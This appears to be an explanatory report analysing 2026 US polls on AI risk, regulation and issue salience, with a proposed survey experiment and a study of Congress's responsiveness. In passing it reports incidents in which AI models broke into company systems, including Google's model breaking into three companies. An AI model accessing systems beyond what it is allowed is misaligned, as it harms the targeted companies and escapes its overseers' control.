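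Party leaders may have contributed to the gap between liberals and conservatives. President Trump has embraced the AI industry since returning to office in 2025, which may have made people who distrust him more suspicious of it. On September 14, 2026, he called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, while Democrats used his resistance to regulation against Republicans in the midterm campaign. Political scientists call such signals party cues. Voters who know little about an issue often adopt the position of politicians they trust, or oppose the position of politicians they dislike. But conservatives' concern about extinction did not fall in YouGov's series, so if party cues explain the gap, they seem to have influenced mainly liberals.

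### Five polls on the speed of AI

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 on whether AI was moving too fast or whether companies should slow down. The share who agreed ranged from 55 to 77 percent. AP-NORC, listed in the table, is a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago.

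| Pollster | Interviews | Question | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January 23–26 | Is the use of AI moving too quickly? | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18 | Should companies stop or slow AI development? | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac | September 24–27 | Should companies stop or slow down until someone can evaluate the systems' safety? | 77% | not published | not published |
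| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov | October 2–5 | Is AI advancing too quickly? | 71% | 82% | 59% |

The two most extreme results came from polls about a week apart. CBS asked what companies should do about the speed of AI research and development, and 37 percent of respondents wanted to keep the current pace, while 12 percent wanted companies to stop. Quinnipiac specified that stopping or slowing down would last only until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. In that poll, 14 percent chose the current pace and 30 percent wanted companies to stop. Quinnipiac's wording gave people a reason to slow down and promised an end to the delay, so it is not surprising that more of them agreed.

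YouGov conducted the interviews for both the CBS and the Economist polls, yet their results differed by 16 points. The Economist asked about AI's speed, while CBS asked what American companies should do. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still not want American companies to slow down, perhaps because Chinese ones would not. The Economist poll also covered only registered voters and took place about two weeks later, so wording probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

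Comparing Fox's January poll with the CBS or Quinnipiac poll does not show how the break-ins or the resignation affected public opinion. The CBS comparison would suggest slightly less anxiety about AI's speed, and the Quinnipiac comparison an increase of 18 points. The party figures could be misread in a similar way. Democrats were 10 points more likely than Republicans to say AI was moving too fast in January, and 22 or 23 points more likely in the two autumn polls with fairly similar questions. The apparent widening fits YouGov's finding on liberals, but Fox asked about the "use" of AI instead of its development.

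Even polls with identical wording can produce different results. In April 2023, YouGov asked the same question about a six-month pause on some AI development twice, only days apart. Support was 69 percent in the first survey and 61 percent in the second, which covered only citizens and asked different questions beforehand. Support can therefore shift by eight points between two polls even when nothing important has happened.

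### Support for regulation

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66 percent of respondents wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, up from 60 percent in December 2025. Only 12 percent wanted less. E&E News' *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds* describes the firm as Democratic-aligned and focused on testing political messages. This is a reason to be cautious about how the firm chooses and words its questions, but less of a reason to doubt a change between two of its own polls.

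Six points is a modest increase. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, as is common, sampling error could account for a difference of about four points, so the increase is probably real but could be quite small. The increase also took place over ten months that included Grok's fake nudes, Mythos, the break-ins, the resignation and most of an election campaign.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) helps to narrow the dates by comparing a survey that ended in March with one that ran from June 16 to July 19. Demand for regulation held steady between them, although opposition to local data centres rose from 49 to 61 percent. The second survey ended two days before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. If Navigator's respondents followed the same pattern, their support for regulation rose either before March or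 after mid-July. A rise after mid-July could be partly due to the break-ins or the resignation.

In October, Navigator Research found that 74 percent of Democrats, 61 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of independents still supported regulation. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) had described AI regulation in December 2025 as one of the few issues with similar support across parties. The 13-point gap between Democrats and Republicans suggests that this had become less true, and that Democrats account for more of the increase. But most Republican voters still wanted more regulation, while their party's leaders in Washington resisted it.

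Legislators can learn little about which bill to pass from general support for regulation. Quinnipiac found in September that 86 percent of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if the standards slowed development. Navigator Research let people choose up to three bodies they trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts came first with 48 percent, compared with 33 percent for a new federal agency and 21 percent for AI companies. The Senate's draft bill would have relied on the commerce secretary instead.

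The public seems less certain about overriding state laws, the other half of the Senate's proposed bargain. In a YouGov poll in the spring, 31 percent supported the federal government blocking state AI laws, 40 percent opposed it, and 30 percent were not sure. But 75 percent of the same respondents wanted more regulation in general. Politicians could therefore probably argue for or against such a bargain without most voters objecting.

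### How highly people rank AI

Before the summer, even voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction seldom treated it as a political priority. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27 percent thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

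These figures imply that only about 2 percent of voters both thought AI would probably cause human extinction and ranked AI among their top two issues. That is about 7 percent of those who expected extinction. Among the other 73 percent of voters, between 5 and 6 percent ranked AI that highly, or about 4 percent of all voters. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely to treat AI as a top issue, and rounding could account for the difference.

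This may be because people expect the extinction to come long after they are dead, or doubt that any politician could prevent it. Many may also answer such a question without much thought, as YouGov's 2023 experiment with nine causes of extinction suggests. Whatever the reason, a warning that persuades more people that AI is deadly might not by itself put more pressure on Congress.

AI was nevertheless becoming more important to the public before the break-ins. In March, Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) ranked AI 30th of 40 issues in importance, but found that it was rising faster than any other. The firm, which did this work for a climate campaign, used maxdiff, a method in which people repeatedly pick the most and least important items from short lists. This makes it harder for them to call everything important.

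The best polling series that continues into the autumn comes from Navigator Research, which asked people to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on.

| Poll | AI among top five issues |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 16% |
| October 2026 | 21% |

Navigator's 21 percent is not comparable with The Argument's 6 percent, because an issue can reach a top five much more easily than a top two. But Navigator's own figure rose by 4 points in the eight months to August and by 10 points in the next two months. This is the strongest polling evidence that something in the summer or autumn raised AI on the public's agenda. By October, AI was level with crime and taxes, though far behind inflation (61 percent), jobs and the economy (44 percent) and health care (41 percent).

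The increase does not show which event mattered. The first five points appeared in Navigator's September poll, whose dates are unclear, so some or all of that rise may predate Coxon's resignation. The next five came while party leaders were arguing over AI and candidates were campaigning on data centres.

People who rank AI highly as an issue do not necessarily fear it. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), based on interviews from October 1 to 5, found that 46 percent viewed AI favourably and 45 percent unfavourably. A month earlier, the figures had been 42 and 51 percent. AI had become more salient and slightly more popular. The September arguments may have made people think about AI's benefits as well as its dangers, but the change is small enough that much of it could be due to chance.

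By October, safety was at least a large part of what worried people about AI. When Navigator Research asked for their top two concerns, 44 percent chose AI's effect on safety and security, compared with 35 percent each for the economy and society. But the safety option combined scams, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons with threats to humanity, so people worried only about scams could have chosen it, as could people who agreed with Coxon.

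After the elections, Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) reported that the position it labelled progressive led by double digits on AI in a poll of 3,000 midterm voters. Respondents were choosing between positions as Navigator described them, so the result does not show how many had voted because of AI.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

Even if a pollster had asked large samples identical questions on September 7 and September 21 and found that worry rose by five points, the comparison could not show which of several events caused the increase. In those two weeks, Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger and others endorsed his warning, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, AI-related stocks fell, Trump dismissed the danger, and Google disclosed that its own model had broken into three companies. Much of the coverage of the resignation also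 mentioned the earlier break-ins.

A survey experiment could separate the influences by randomly choosing what each respondent reads. Half the respondents would read a short news report of a researcher's resignation from an AI company, and the other half a report of similar length on an unrelated subject. A second random draw would select half of all respondents to read about an AI agent breaking into a company's systems, and a third would select half to read that the president had called the danger a hoax. This gives eight groups, including one that reads about none of the three. Because the groups are random, they should otherwise be alike, and any large difference in their later answers must come from what they read.

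Researchers could then ask about extinction using YouGov's wording and about regulation using Navigator's, so that the results could be compared with existing polls. If reading about the resignation made people more worried whether or not they had also read about a break-in, the resignation would have an effect of its own. If it made them more worried only when they had also read about the break-in, that would support the view that Coxon's warning depended on the summer's incidents. Comparing liberals and conservatives who read the president's remark would test the effect of party cues.

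The sample would have to be large. If about half of people are worried to begin with, the number needed in each half of the sample is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ d²

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting, 1.96 reflects the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect. For a difference of five points, d is 0.05 and n is about 1,570, or 3,140 people in all. Testing whether the resignation has a different effect on people who have also read about a break-in takes about four times as many, some 12,500, because it compares two differences, each with its own sampling error.

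YouGov ran a much simpler version in April 2023. It randomly assigned each of its 1,000 respondents one of three wordings of a question about a six-month pause: a plain one, one that quoted technology leaders' fears, and one that added the critics' reply. Support was 57, 61 and 60 percent, respectively. YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect, but with only about 330 people in each group, it could easily have missed a difference of five points. The experiment shows that the method is cheap and practical, and suggests that one sentence about experts' fears changes few people's answers.

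The main difficulty would be that most Americans have probably already heard about the real events. People in the comparison group might remember Coxon without a reminder, which would make his resignation look less influential than it was. Researchers could instead use an invented resignation at an invented company and tell respondents the truth afterwards, although an invented researcher would not have Hubinger's support. They could also prepare for the next crisis by interviewing a new random sample every day, then comparing people who happened to answer just before the news with those who answered just after.

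Salience is harder to test this way, because people who have just read about AI can easily guess which issue they are expected to choose from a list. Asking for their priorities two weeks later, in what looks like a separate survey, would work better and would also show how long the effect lasted.

### Whether Congress follows the public

Public concern affects policy only if policymakers respond to it. Daniel Schiff, a technology policy researcher at Purdue University, studied whether they do so for AI in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024). He collected about five million tweets about AI from members of the public and messages about AI from members of the 115th and 116th Congresses (January 2017 to January 2021). He used text analysis to identify whether each message presented AI as an economic, geopolitical or ethical matter.

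Schiff used time-series models to find out whether changes in what the public discussed came before changes in what members of Congress discussed. One of them, a vector autoregression, predicts each series from the recent past of both. For attention in Congress, it has the general form

Cₜ = a + b₁Cₜ₋₁ + … + bₖCₜ₋ₖ + g₁Pₜ₋₁ + … + gₖPₜ₋ₖ + eₜ

where Cₜ is attention in Congress in period t, P is public attention, k is the number of earlier periods included, and eₜ is whatever the model fails to predict. If the g terms are clearly different from zero, past public attention helps to predict Congress's attention even after taking account of what Congress was already discussing. A second equation does the same in the other direction, to check whether the public was following Congress instead.

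He found that public attention to AI led policymakers' attention overall, but when he separated the subjects, only public discussion of AI's economic side had this influence. Discussion of ethical questions, the category closest to safety, did not. If this still holds, voters' anger about jobs and electricity bills should move Congress more than their fear of extinction, even among voters who feel both.

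The study has limits as evidence about 2026. People who tweeted about AI were not typical voters, and a member of Congress's tweets don't show how that member would vote on a bill. News coverage might also have influenced both groups, with the public reacting faster, in which case public attention would predict Congress's attention without causing it. The study period ended almost two years before ChatGPT launched, when few people knowingly used AI and hardly any politicians campaigned on it. After an election in which AI was a major issue, members of Congress may pay more attention to voters' views on its dangers.
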